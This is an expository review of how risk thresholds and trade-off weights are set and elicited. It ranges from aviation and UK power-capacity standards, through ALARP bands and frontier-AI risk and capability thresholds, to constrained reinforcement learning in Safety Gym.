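One of the smaller rules explicitly takes cost into account. For a significant hidden failure, one that the crew would not notice, the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure may last must not exceed 1 in 1,000. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours therefore needs a check every 100 hours. If the manufacturer shows that this is impractical because such frequent checks would mean complicated work on the flight line, with more mistakes and expense, it may instead keep the duration as short as it can.

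### Three hours a year without enough electricity

The UK government holds auctions that pay British power stations to be available, so it must decide how much capacity to buy. Its standard is a loss of load expectation of three hours a year, meaning that supply falls short of demand for three hours in an average year. Its *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives this limit from a trade-off between two prices.

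The cost of new capacity is £47.18 a year for each kilowatt, based on the cheapest new plant, a gas turbine that would run only at times of peak demand. The value of lost load is a weight that measures the harm to customers of going without a unit of electricity. The government put it at £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose there are H hours of shortage a year. One more kilowatt of capacity would supply one more kilowatt-hour in each of those hours, which is worth £16.95 × H to customers. With five hours of shortage, the extra kilowatt prevents about £85 of harm and costs £47, so the government should buy it. With one hour, it prevents only £17 of harm. The two sides balance when

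H = 47.18 / 16.95 ≈ 2.8 hours.

The government's appendix reaches the same result with calculus, by finding the capacity that maximises the benefit of a reliable supply minus the harm of shortages and the cost of electricity. At that capacity, one more kilowatt reduces the harm by as much as it raises the cost. Each kilowatt reduces unmet demand by one kilowatt-hour per hour of shortage, so the equation contains H.

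The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the price it implies. At the time, France aimed for three hours, the Netherlands for four and Ireland for eight. If new capacity cost as much in Ireland as in Britain, the Irish standard would imply that a lost kilowatt-hour does £5.90 of harm, about a third of the British figure.

Both inputs were uncertain, so the government worked out the standard for nine combinations, in hours per year:

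| Value of lost load | Plant cost £31.89 | Plant cost £47.18 | Plant cost £66.21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £35.49 per kWh (small businesses) | 0.90 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| £16.95 per kWh (weighted average) | 1.88 | 2.78 | 3.91 |
| £10.29 per kWh (households) | 3.10 | 4.59 | 6.43 |

The plant costs differ mainly because the government's assumptions ranged from a 35-year lifetime and a 6% required return to a 20-year lifetime and a 9% return. The choice of whose losses to count makes a bigger difference. At the central plant cost, households' own valuation would justify 4.6 hours of shortage and small businesses' valuation only 1.3, but one standard has to serve both. The calculation leaves out large industrial users because the government assumed that they could adjust their consumption or take part in the auctions themselves.

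The trade-off therefore depends on the value of lost load, which came from a survey. The consultancy London Economics asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical outages and sums of money. As is common in such surveys, people wanted more money to accept an outage than they would pay to avoid one. The government used the higher figures.

Around the same time, the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a price of £6,000 per megawatt-hour for disconnections in its rules for settling accounts between electricity companies. Several respondents to the government's consultation called this inconsistent. The government answered that the auctions already pay for capacity, so the settlement price could be lower and still encourage companies to respond quickly in a shortage. That is fair, but it means a weight chosen for one purpose may be badly wrong for another. For example, dividing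 the plant cost by £6 per kilowatt-hour instead of £16.95 would have given a standard of 7.9 hours.

Thirteen years later, the three-hour standard is still law. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026), both of the standard's inputs are more than ten years old, and governments have in practice bought more capacity than a plain reading of the standard would require. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) recommends how much to buy using a method called least-worst regret. It calculates the cost of a wrong decision for each possible amount in each scenario, pricing shortages at the value of lost load and surplus capacity at the cost of new plant. It then picks the amount with the lowest worst-case cost. In 2025 and 2026, it added a margin to keep the level of caution that ministers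 had accepted before. For the winter of 2027/28, this margin is 0.4 gigawatts of the recommended 5.0.

The panel describes this history as a revealed preference for more security and wants the government to review the standard. If the purchases corresponded to, say, 1.5 hours of shortage a year, they would imply that each lost kilowatt-hour does about £31 of harm, nearly twice the surveyed value. The difference could mean that ministers value reliability more than customers do. It could also reflect the system operator's incentives. The panel points out that NESO would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for surplus capacity.

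The comparison also mixes two definitions of a shortage. The standard counts an hour as a shortage once the operator has to start taking emergency measures, but the operator can often lower the voltage or call on other reserves without disconnecting anyone. The value of lost load apparently measures the harm of a disconnection. If so, an average hour of shortage does less harm than the formula assumes, and the same calculation would justify more than three hours.

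The standard also counts hours of shortage regardless of how large the shortage is, so an hour when supply is 1% short counts as much as one when it is 20% short. LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, two consultancies the government commissioned to review the measure, warn that it may not reflect the new risks of a fully decarbonised power system.

### Bands of tolerable risk

British safety regulation uses two thresholds with something like a weight between them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that for nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that dates from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974. Typically, an operator has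 done enough when the cost of reducing the risk further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues trace this test to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations by the UK Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, and a new filter would cut each person's yearly risk of death from 50 in a million to 20 in a million. This prevents 0.03 deaths a year on average. If preventing one death is worth £2 million (an invented figure, like the others here), the benefit is £60,000 a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the filter only if it cost less than £60,000 a year. Under the gross disproportion test, the operator would also have to fit it at £70,000 and perhaps at £150,000, but surely not at £5 million. In effect, this test multiplies the weight given to preventing a death by a factor greater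 than 1.

The size of that factor strongly affects how far the hospital reduces collisions. For the robot with the smooth curve, the best reward is 20√c points at c collisions per 1,000 trips. Suppose that more than ten collisions is unacceptable, fewer than one is broadly acceptable, and each collision does 2.5 points of harm. With a factor of 1, the hospital would stop reducing collisions at 16, so the upper limit would hold them at ten. A factor of 2 raises the weight to 5 and brings collisions down to four. A factor of 4 raises it to 10 and brings them down to one. A regulator who says only that the cost must not be grossly disproportionate could mean any of these factors.

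Critics call the ALARP principle vague, and some say it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. Its defenders value the continuing pressure on companies to reduce risk, which a plain threshold does not create.

In the middle band, the operator makes the trade-off case by case. For risks above the upper limit, guidance often says that benefits should not count. Koessler and colleagues reply that this can only apply to using the limit, because whoever sets it should consider the benefits. They cite the 1992 document as an example of regulators looking at the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. That ties the limit to choices people have made, but a driver benefits from driving, while someone who lives near a nuclear plant may benefit little from it.

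Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, according to Koessler and colleagues. This may be why so many fields limit any one person's risk of death to 1 in a million per year. Limits for accidents that kill many people at once vary far more. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ per year, in a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to 10⁻¹¹ per year, in a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The differences between these activities hardly justify limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

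Some of the variation comes from deliberate caution about large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵ a year for an accident with 10 deaths but 10⁻⁷ for one with 100, so the larger accident must be a hundred times less likely. At these limits, the larger accident causes a tenth as many deaths a year on average as the smaller one. A designer who multiplied deaths by a fixed weight could not express this preference, because one accident with 100 deaths would count the same as ten accidents with 10 deaths each.

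Shipping regulators are among the few to have based a limit on systematic cost-benefit analysis. They calculated aviation's company revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. Their method takes a weight from aviation instead of a threshold, so an industry with more revenue is allowed to cause more deaths.

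### Risk and capability thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues collected these precedents for companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The harms they consider include biological weapons made with a model's help and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be, from capability thresholds. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that requires the company to add safeguards before going further.

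Regulators also use a third measure, the amount of computation that went into training a model. It is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to the model's capabilities and an even rougher guide to its risk. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination.

Risk thresholds are arguably more principled than capability thresholds, because a risk threshold limits the harm itself. With risk thresholds, a company can hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one area than in another without anyone noticing. A company that fixes its risk threshold in advance will also find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

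Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks from AI systems. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst events are rare, and people don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A company that wants to release a model can exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate. Testing a model's capabilities is much easier than estimating its risks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

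To get from one to the other, a company needs a risk model, which is a description of the steps by which a capability could lead to harm. Suppose a company decides that a new model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a successful cyberattack on a power grid. Twenty groups attempt such an attack each year. Each has to write a working program for the break-in, which is where the model could help, and the chance that everything else goes right is 1 in 1,000. If the model raises a group's chance of writing the program by x, it adds about

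20 × x × 0.001

to the yearly chance of an attack. This equals 1 in 1,000 when x is 0.05. The company can then set its capability threshold at an improvement of five percentage points and test for it by giving the task to people with and without the model.

The figures in this example are invented, and a real company would have trouble estimating the real ones. If 200 groups attempt an attack instead of 20, the capability threshold falls to half a percentage point. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For instance, a company with good reason to distrust its risk estimates might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax according to them.

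In the example, the choice of 1 in 1,000 sets the trade-off. Koessler and colleagues split that choice into three questions: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. They doubt that copying another industry's number is enough, because AI's benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's. A systematic cost-benefit analysis may therefore be necessary. But the shipping regulators' method, which measures benefits by revenue, would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

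A limit on the risk a model "may add at most" also requires choosing a baseline. If each company compares its new model with a world in which rivals have already released similar ones, each may find that its model adds almost nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to.

### Whether aviation's numbers carry over

None of the inputs to the aviation calculation is available for AI. There is no long record of AI catastrophes to take a rate from, no estimate of the share that models cause, and no list of about 100 ways in which a model could fail catastrophically. The per-hour unit is also a problem, because if people used a model for a billion hours in a day, a limit of one in a billion per hour would allow one catastrophe a day for each failure condition.

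Aviation may offer a useful precedent. When the FAA could not calculate a probability for evacuation equipment, it required particular design features instead. A capability threshold that triggers specified safeguards works in much the same way.

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found experts in two minds about borrowing from other industries. The researchers, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, invited 379 experts in September and October 2024, and 166 took part. The experts rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores:

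| Statement, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Base them on thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Base them on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
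| Other industries' risk thresholds may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |

On average, the experts favoured using other industries' thresholds but agreed that those thresholds might not apply. These answers are compatible if the thresholds are only a starting point. Expert opinion, other industries' thresholds and cost-benefit analysis received nearly equal support, which suggests that the field has no settled method. One respondent to a public consultation accompanying the survey wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

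The experts supported the British system of bands more clearly than any method of setting its numbers. They agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and one below which it is broadly acceptable (0.91), and that companies whose risks fall in between should add safeguards unless the costs are grossly disproportionate (0.90). They were neutral about basing the levels on everyday risks, as British regulators had done.

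They also agreed mildly (0.54 on average) that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues propose. Respondents from the private sector averaged −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. The overall average was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release.

The survey is weaker evidence for thresholds in general. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether thresholds are the right tool, and acknowledge that the survey may have implied that thresholds are. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds, and several of that paper's proposals appear among the survey's statements. Only 116 of the 166 participants finished the questionnaire.

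### Who sets the level for AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. In June of that year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. They call Google's 2018 principles a very vague risk threshold. In those principles, Google promised to proceed in the face of material risks only where it believed that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". This reverses the test of gross disproportion by requiring the benefits to be much larger than the risks, but it also leaves the factor unspecified.

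Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published more detailed policies, and Schuett and colleagues cite the 2025 versions as examples of capability thresholds. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do. They note that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if attackers have no access to the model.

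The EU's AI Act requires measures against the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of those risks. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) asks signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities, to which they may add risk estimates. They must also justify why using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. The Code does not set an acceptable probability, so each company decides how much risk to accept and must defend its reasoning to the regulator.

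Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators set the acceptable level of risk, since much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The surveyed experts did not want governments to do this alone, but they objected far more strongly to leaving it to companies.

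## Can people state thresholds and weights reliably?

People can usually state a threshold or weight, but the number they give depends a good deal on how the question is asked. Their weights should change when the range of possible outcomes changes, but they barely do. Questions about specific trade-offs work better than questions about importance. Researchers know much less about how reliably people state thresholds, and using a program to learn thresholds from people's behaviour poses a separate difficulty.

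### Why importance needs a range

Suppose a colleague asks the hospital's designer how important safety is if deliveries count for 100, and she says 80. Her answer doesn't give a weight, because the colleague doesn't know how much safety she was comparing with how many deliveries. Avoiding four collisions a week may be worth 80% as much to her as 200 extra trips, but avoiding one collision is surely worth less.

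Swing weighting, a standard method in decision analysis, settles the range first. For the five driving styles, it works like this:

1. The designer notes the worst and best levels on offer, which are 200 and 400 trips a week, and four collisions and none.
2. She imagines a robot with the worst of both and picks the improvement she would most like to make. Say she picks the 200 extra trips. This improvement, called a swing, gets 100 points.
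3. She rates the other swing, from four collisions to none, against it. Say she gives it 80 points.
4. She converts the points into a weight. Avoiding four collisions is worth 80% of 200 trips, or 160 trips, so avoiding one is worth 40.

A weight of 40 trips per collision selects moderate driving. If the hospital bans brisk and fast driving, the remaining styles range from 200 to 360 trips and from no collisions to two. The designer's view of collisions hasn't changed, so avoiding two of them is still worth 80 trips to her. That is half of the new 160-trip range, so she should now give safety 50 points. If she still gives it 80 points, her weight becomes 0.8 × 160 / 2 = 64 trips per collision. The robot then drives slowly instead of moderately, even though the ban removed only styles she would never have chosen.

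Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes using swing weights at a two-day meeting where food safety experts ranked categories of dry food for two United Nations agencies. One criterion was the number of healthy years of life lost in outbreaks since 1990. This ranged from 18 for seeds to 136 for dried protein products, so the weight on disease referred to that difference, not to disease in general. Without dried protein products, the highest figure would have been 119, for nuts. The swing would have been 15% smaller, and the experts should have cut its weight by 15% relative to the others.

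### Weights that barely move

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested whether people adjust their weights when the range of outcomes changes. They obtained weights by two methods, and with both, people adjusted less than multiattribute utility theory requires. The shortfall was smaller when the weights were estimated statistically by regression than when people stated the ratios between weights directly.

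One study measured range sensitivity with an index that is 0 if people leave their weights unchanged when an attribute's range changes and 1 if they adjust them correctly. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists values from 0.17 to 0.75 for that study, with a mean of 0.34. He also says that the adjustments were typically half as large as they should have been. That doesn't quite match the mean, but by both figures the adjustments were too small.

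The method matters a lot. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking, and Monat reports these index values:

| Method | Range sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Rating importance directly | 0.12 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Fischer's explanation is that people respond more to the range when a method makes them compare values across attributes. We can apply the index to the hospital example by treating it as the share of the necessary change that people make. After the ban, the designer should move from 80 points to 50. Moving 12% of the way would take her to 76 points, or 61 trips per collision, and the robot would still drive slowly. Moving 62% would take her to 61 points, or 49 trips per collision, and she would get the moderate driving she wanted.

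Monat ran experiments on decisions in which the options had nearly the same price. He asked people for swing weights over the small range of prices on offer, and for importance weights over a wide range that they set themselves by saying which price deserved a score of 0 and which a 10. In one experiment, 44 people considered televisions whose prices typically differed by $19. Where the two methods favoured different televisions, the median weight on price was 0.32 for both, although the importance weights covered a range of about $1,600 and the swing weights a range of $19. Where the methods agreed, the median swing weight was only 0.10.

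Monat recommends importance weights with the wide, self-chosen range, which did better than swing weighting in two of his three experiments and equally well in the third. But he looked for cases where swing weighting was likely to fail, so his results are weak evidence about decisions where the options differ widely on everything. A designer who followed his advice would also have to say how many collisions deserve a score of 0, which is similar to stating a threshold.

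It is unclear why people adjust their weights so little when the range changes. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when someone adds or removes an option. Beattie and Baron's 1991 experiments, which Monat describes, fit this idea. The range had no effect on the weights in five of the six experiments. It had a substantial effect in the sixth, which used made-up scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew. But if people had a reliable range in mind, weights based on it should be more accurate, and von Nitzsch and Weber found no such advantage.

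### Asking for the exchange rate

Trade-off questions performed best in Fischer's comparison. The standard source for them is Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The analyst makes an outcome worse in one respect and asks how much it must improve in another to compensate.

Moderate driving, in this example, gives 360 trips and two collisions. An analyst might ask whether the designer would prefer 500 trips and three collisions, and she says yes. He then asks about 370 trips and three collisions, which she rejects. He keeps narrowing the gap until she can't choose, say at 400 trips and three collisions. To her, the third collision is then as bad as losing 40 trips.

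Whoever asks the questions has to continue until the designer is indifferent between the two options. If she is happy to accept one more collision for 140 extra trips, her exchange rate is lower than 140, and a weight of 140 would make the robot drive very slowly. Her answer also depends on whether she is asked what she would demand to accept a collision or what she would give up to prevent one, as answers did in the British survey on power cuts. If she demands 70 extra trips to accept a third collision but would give up only 25 to prevent it, a weight based on her first answer leads to slow driving and one based on her second leads to brisk driving. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 mistakes that people frequently make with such questions.

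Asking the designer again from a different starting point is a useful check. If she says the first collision is as bad as losing 15 trips and the fourth is as bad as losing 90, no single weight describes her view. Her answers are consistent and mean that harm rises steeply as collisions add up. By Weitzman's reasoning, she should consider a threshold or a rising schedule of charges instead of a fixed weight.

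The designer can also use trade-off questions to compare options without calculating a weight. In the *Even swaps* method, she would ask how many trips she would give up to reduce the collisions in moderate driving from two to one. If the answer is 40, moderate driving is equivalent to 320 trips with one collision. Slow driving also has one collision but makes only 300 trips, so moderate driving is better.

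### Comparing whole outcomes

People can also say which of two outcomes they prefer, without stating a number. Suppose brisk driving completes 30 more trips than moderate driving but causes a third collision. If the designer prefers moderate driving, she considers that collision worse than losing 30 trips. Suppose slow driving avoids the second collision but completes 60 fewer trips than moderate driving. If she still prefers moderate driving, she considers that collision less bad than losing 60 trips. Assuming every collision is equally bad, these two answers put her penalty weight between 30 and 60 trips per collision.

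Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, developed this approach for problems with many objectives. They argue that people find it unnatural to put a number on how much they like something, and that the number may change with their mood. Their program uses only achievable outcomes that no other outcome beats on every objective. It shows the user two of these and asks them to pick one. It then updates a statistical model that estimates how much the user would like each outcome and how uncertain each estimate is. Next, it selects a new outcome that might improve on the best so far, and the user compares the two.

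In a second version, the user adds each new outcome to a ranked list of all the earlier ones, so the program learns how it compares with all of them. With simulated users whose preferences the researchers had defined, ranking generally led to better outcomes than pairwise comparison, especially when the users made errors. Assuming at the start that all objectives matter equally also helped, but only for the first few questions. When the program kept that assumption, it eventually did worse than without it.

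The advantage disappeared with real people. Fifty online workers had one minute per method to choose between job offers that differed in salary, probation time and days working from home. They answered about 15 pairwise questions or 8 to 10 ranking questions, and reached similar results with both. Ranking was the most popular method. But the researchers had told the workers what to prefer by describing an imaginary person in words. The study therefore tested whether people can apply preferences they are given, while a designer may have difficulty because she doesn't yet know her own.

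In a trial with the city of Amsterdam, Zintgraf and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic under 256 traffic-light settings and measured 11 objectives, such as delays and queues in different directions. They kept the 75 settings that no other setting beat on every objective. Two of the city's traffic experts then looked for the best setting in two ways, by ranking the settings and by comparing them in pairs. They chose the same setting when ranking but different ones when comparing pairs, so at least one expert's favourite must have changed with the method. Two experts are too few to show how common this is, but both were professionals judging a problem from their daily work.

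### Levels that are good enough

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people usually set an aspiration level for each goal, a result they would accept as good enough, and take the first option that meets all their levels, rather than weighing every goal against every other. They raise their levels if such options are easy to find and lower them if they find none.

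The hospital's designer might ask for at least 350 trips and at most two collisions. Moderate driving meets both levels. If she asks for at least 350 trips and at most one collision, no driving style meets both, so she has to relax one. Setting levels spares her the trade-off only if the levels are compatible.

An aspiration level for collisions is a threshold that the designer can state in collisions per week, without thinking about swings or points. But on Simon's account, it depends on what she has come to expect. If the hospital's old robots had ten collisions a week, four a week may sound excellent to her.

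There is little direct evidence on whether stated thresholds have such faults, because the experiments on range sensitivity all concern weights. Montibeller calls the behavioural research on how people express their values "rather limited" compared with the research on how they judge probabilities. Published thresholds show some suspicious patterns. For example, two research teams applied the same limit of 25 to different counts of violations, and many industries share a one-in-a-million limit. People may well be anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they already have in mind. But a round number is also easy to remember, and a regulator can have good reasons to copy a limit that has worked elsewhere.

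Giving the same threshold when the available robots change may not be a mistake. If harm jumps after the fourth collision, the limit should be four whichever robots are available. If every collision does 5 points of harm, the right limit depends on the trade-off curve between reward and collisions. For a robot whose best reward at c collisions per 1,000 trips is k√c points, the right limit is 4 if k is 20 and 9 if k is 30. A designer who says four in both cases is making much the same mistake as the people who left their weights unchanged. The opposite mistake is to change a limit that should stay the same. To test for it, the hospital could ask two groups of nurses for a limit, after showing one group robots with up to four collisions and the other robots with up to 20. If harm does jump after the fourth collision, both groups should give the same answer.

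Asking several people helps only if they answer independently. *Value Focused Thinking*, a summary of a book by Keeney, advises asking each person separately for their objectives, so that they don't anchor on whoever speaks first. The same precaution makes sense for thresholds, but it would not remove a bias that everyone shares. Relying on expert opinion, which the AI experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues mildly favoured, has this weakness. People's answers may also reflect the outcome they want. Montibeller warns that some will add an objective to an analysis because it favours an option they already want, and a manager who wants brisk driving could likewise say that three collisions are acceptable.

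### Learning the limit from behaviour

The hospital could record how its experienced porters move through the building and have a program infer which limits they observe, instead of asking people for a number. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that people follow many unwritten rules. For instance, drivers slow down in heavy traffic and leave more room behind a truck.

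Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. But if porters never cross the waiting room, this method can't distinguish between crossing being forbidden and crossing being pointless. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and infers a cost function. If crossing the waiting room would save a minute per trip and the porters still go around it, something other than the reward must be keeping them out.

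*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) does this for limits on average cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. The method repeats two steps. First, it trains the policy that earns the most reward while keeping average cost, under the current cost function, at or below the threshold. Then it changes the cost function so that the policies found so far have a higher average cost, while the demonstrators' average cost stays within the threshold. In the hospital, the first robot would cut through the waiting room. The program would raise the cost of doing so, and the next robot would go round. The steps would repeat until the robot behaved like the porters.

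Throughout this process, the threshold stays at a value that the researchers chose beforehand. They could not have learned it together with the cost, because for any positive number m,

C ≤ d is the same condition as mC ≤ md.

The robot may have four collisions whether each counts as 1 toward a limit of 4 or as 2 toward a limit of 8. The two versions permit exactly the same policies, so nobody can tell them apart by watching porters.

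Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix the threshold and say that this loses nothing, provided the cost function can take any value. In their experiments, however, the threshold affected which squares the program treated as harmful, because the neural network that calculates the cost can only output values between 0 and 1. They tried thresholds of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on grids of 49 squares. With higher thresholds, the network assigned high costs to more squares and differed more from the true cost function. Keeping the same constraint with a threshold six times as high would have required costs six times as high, which the network could not produce. At a threshold of 5.99, it could also give the maximum cost to several squares on the demonstrators' own route without putting them over the limit.

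Cost functions that explain the same behaviour can differ in more ways than doubling. In their convergence proof, Gaurav and colleagues use a cost function that is proportional to the reward. For porters who make 360 trips a week, this function would assign a cost of 1 to each trip and set the limit at 360. That rules out every policy that gets more reward than the porters, which is enough for the proof, but collisions don't affect the cost, so a robot that made 360 trips with five collisions would satisfy the constraint. The researchers also expect that if demonstrators perform below their best, the method will learn a constraint that makes their behaviour look optimal. If a porter took a long route out of habit, the robot would learn that the short one is forbidden.

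From about 100 recorded drives on German motorways, the method learned that a car at 72 km/h should stay roughly 60 to 80 metres behind the one in front, measured between their centres, and that the gap should grow with speed. These results are plausible, but the researchers couldn't check their accuracy because nobody knows the true constraint.

Baert and colleagues use a different method, which matches how often the demonstrators and the trained agent do various things. It penalises the agent for behaviour that the demonstrators don't show. Their formulation also contains a budget, which stays fixed while the program adjusts the penalties and the policy.

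A designer can avoid the problem of scale by defining the cost herself. If she counts each collision as 1 and the porters average four per 1,000 trips, then four is an estimate of the limit they keep to. The estimate could be too low, because the constraint may be slack. The porters might tolerate ten collisions but have no reason to move fast enough to have that many.

One average also doesn't show whether the porters keep to a limit or weigh collisions against time. On the smooth curve, where the best reward is 20√c, four collisions per 1,000 trips fits both a threshold of 4 and a weight of 5. To tell which applies, the designer would need to watch the porters in two buildings with different curves. Porters who keep to a limit will have four collisions per 1,000 trips in both buildings, while porters who weigh collisions against time will have more in the building where hurrying gains more.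 Even then, she would have learned only what the porters do. They may hit four door frames per 1,000 trips because the hospital is short of staff, which would be a poor reason to let the robot do the same.

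## How much does the outcome depend on the exact number?

In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues used the same limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode for every robot and task, and gave no reason for choosing it. An arbitrary limit does little harm if a somewhat different one would produce nearly the same behaviour. That is true on some tasks, but on others, raising the limit from 10 to 25 can quadruple the reward.

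### Small changes and large changes

For a small change in the threshold, the designer only needs the implied price, which is the slope of the trade-off curve at the current threshold. Take the robot whose best reward is 20√c points at c collisions per 1,000 trips. At a threshold of 4, the price is 5 points per collision, which leads to these predictions:

| New threshold | Reward predicted from the price | Actual best reward |
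|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | 35 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 45 | 44.7 |
| 16 | 100 | 80 |

For a change of one collision, the prediction is off by less than half a point. For larger changes, it overstates the gain from a looser threshold and understates the loss from a stricter one. The errors always go in these directions when the curve is concave.

To learn the effect of larger changes, the designer normally has to retrain the robot with other thresholds. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an exception, a team of agents that uses the multiplier when choosing actions, so researchers can run the trained team with different multipliers and plot the results without retraining. But the agents trained under a single threshold, so what they learned may be less reliable for behaviour far from that threshold.

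### Eight tasks and 25 weights

Spoor and colleagues (revised March 2026) varied the weights and found that outcomes were sensitive to them over a wide range. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds, which determine a run's random choices.

After tracing each task's trade-off curve with the 25 fixed weights, they picked two cost limits per task and trained agents in three ways: with the fixed weight that matched the limit on the curve, with the plain Lagrangian method and with the damped one. These are the averages for the fixed weights:

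| Task | Limits | Reward | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 (circling inside a boundary) | 10 and 25 | 43.42 and 45.16 | 3.91 and 4.75 |
| PointGoal1 (driving to a goal) | 10 and 25 | 5.80 and 23.80 | 8.49 and 25.48 |
| PointButton1 (pressing buttons) | 10 and 25 | 0.28 and 3.79 | 11.39 and 14.11 |
| PointPush1 (pushing a box) | 10 and 25 | 0.88 and 4.96 | 11.88 and 28.05 |
| Hopper (running) | 25 and 400 | 1,292 and 1,980 | 6 and 429 |
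| Walker2d (running) | 25 and 400 | 2,669 and 4,334 | 3 and 410 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 25 and 400 | 2,862 and 4,089 | 5 and 284 |
| Ant (running) | 25 and 400 | −2,602 and 4,023 | 1 and 506 |

On PointGoal1, a designer who set the limit at 10 instead of 25 would have lost three quarters of the reward. The plain Lagrangian method gave nearly the same result, with a reward of 6.62 at a limit of 10 and 22.83 at 25.

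On PointCircle1, the same change of limit added only 4% to the reward. However, both fixed weights led to costs of 4 or 5, so we can learn little from this comparison about the curve between 10 and 25. The damped method gives a better comparison. Its cost rose from 4.10 to 23.37, and its reward rose 12%, from 41.30 to 46.10.

### Steep and flat stretches

Spoor and colleagues call a limit restrictive where the reward-cost curve is steep, because tightening it there loses a lot of reward. They describe the PointCircle1 curve as steep at costs below about 20 and nearly flat above. Their averages suggest that most of the rise happens at much lower costs, since agents with a cost of about 4 already earned over 41 points. On PointButton1, the slope is about the same throughout.

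The curve for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A designer who measured the slope at a cost of 100 would conclude that loosening the limit gains little, and would miss the larger gains beyond 300.

There is some reason to doubt this shape, because the researchers traced the curve with fixed weights. A curve that becomes steeper again has a dent, and in theory no fixed weight selects a point inside a dent. Perhaps some runs ended on one side of the dent and some on the other, so their average fell in between. The results vary enough for that. With the weight for a limit of 400, the cost averaged 429 with a standard deviation of 199. The plain Lagrangian method did not benefit from the looser limit. Its cost rose from 25 to 358, while its reward stayed at 1,683.

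The curve also depends on the training algorithm. In a smaller test on PointCircle1, with 15 weights and five seeds, Spoor and colleagues replaced their main algorithm with another common one and got a less favourable curve. A designer's sensitivity results may therefore not hold after she changes her algorithm.

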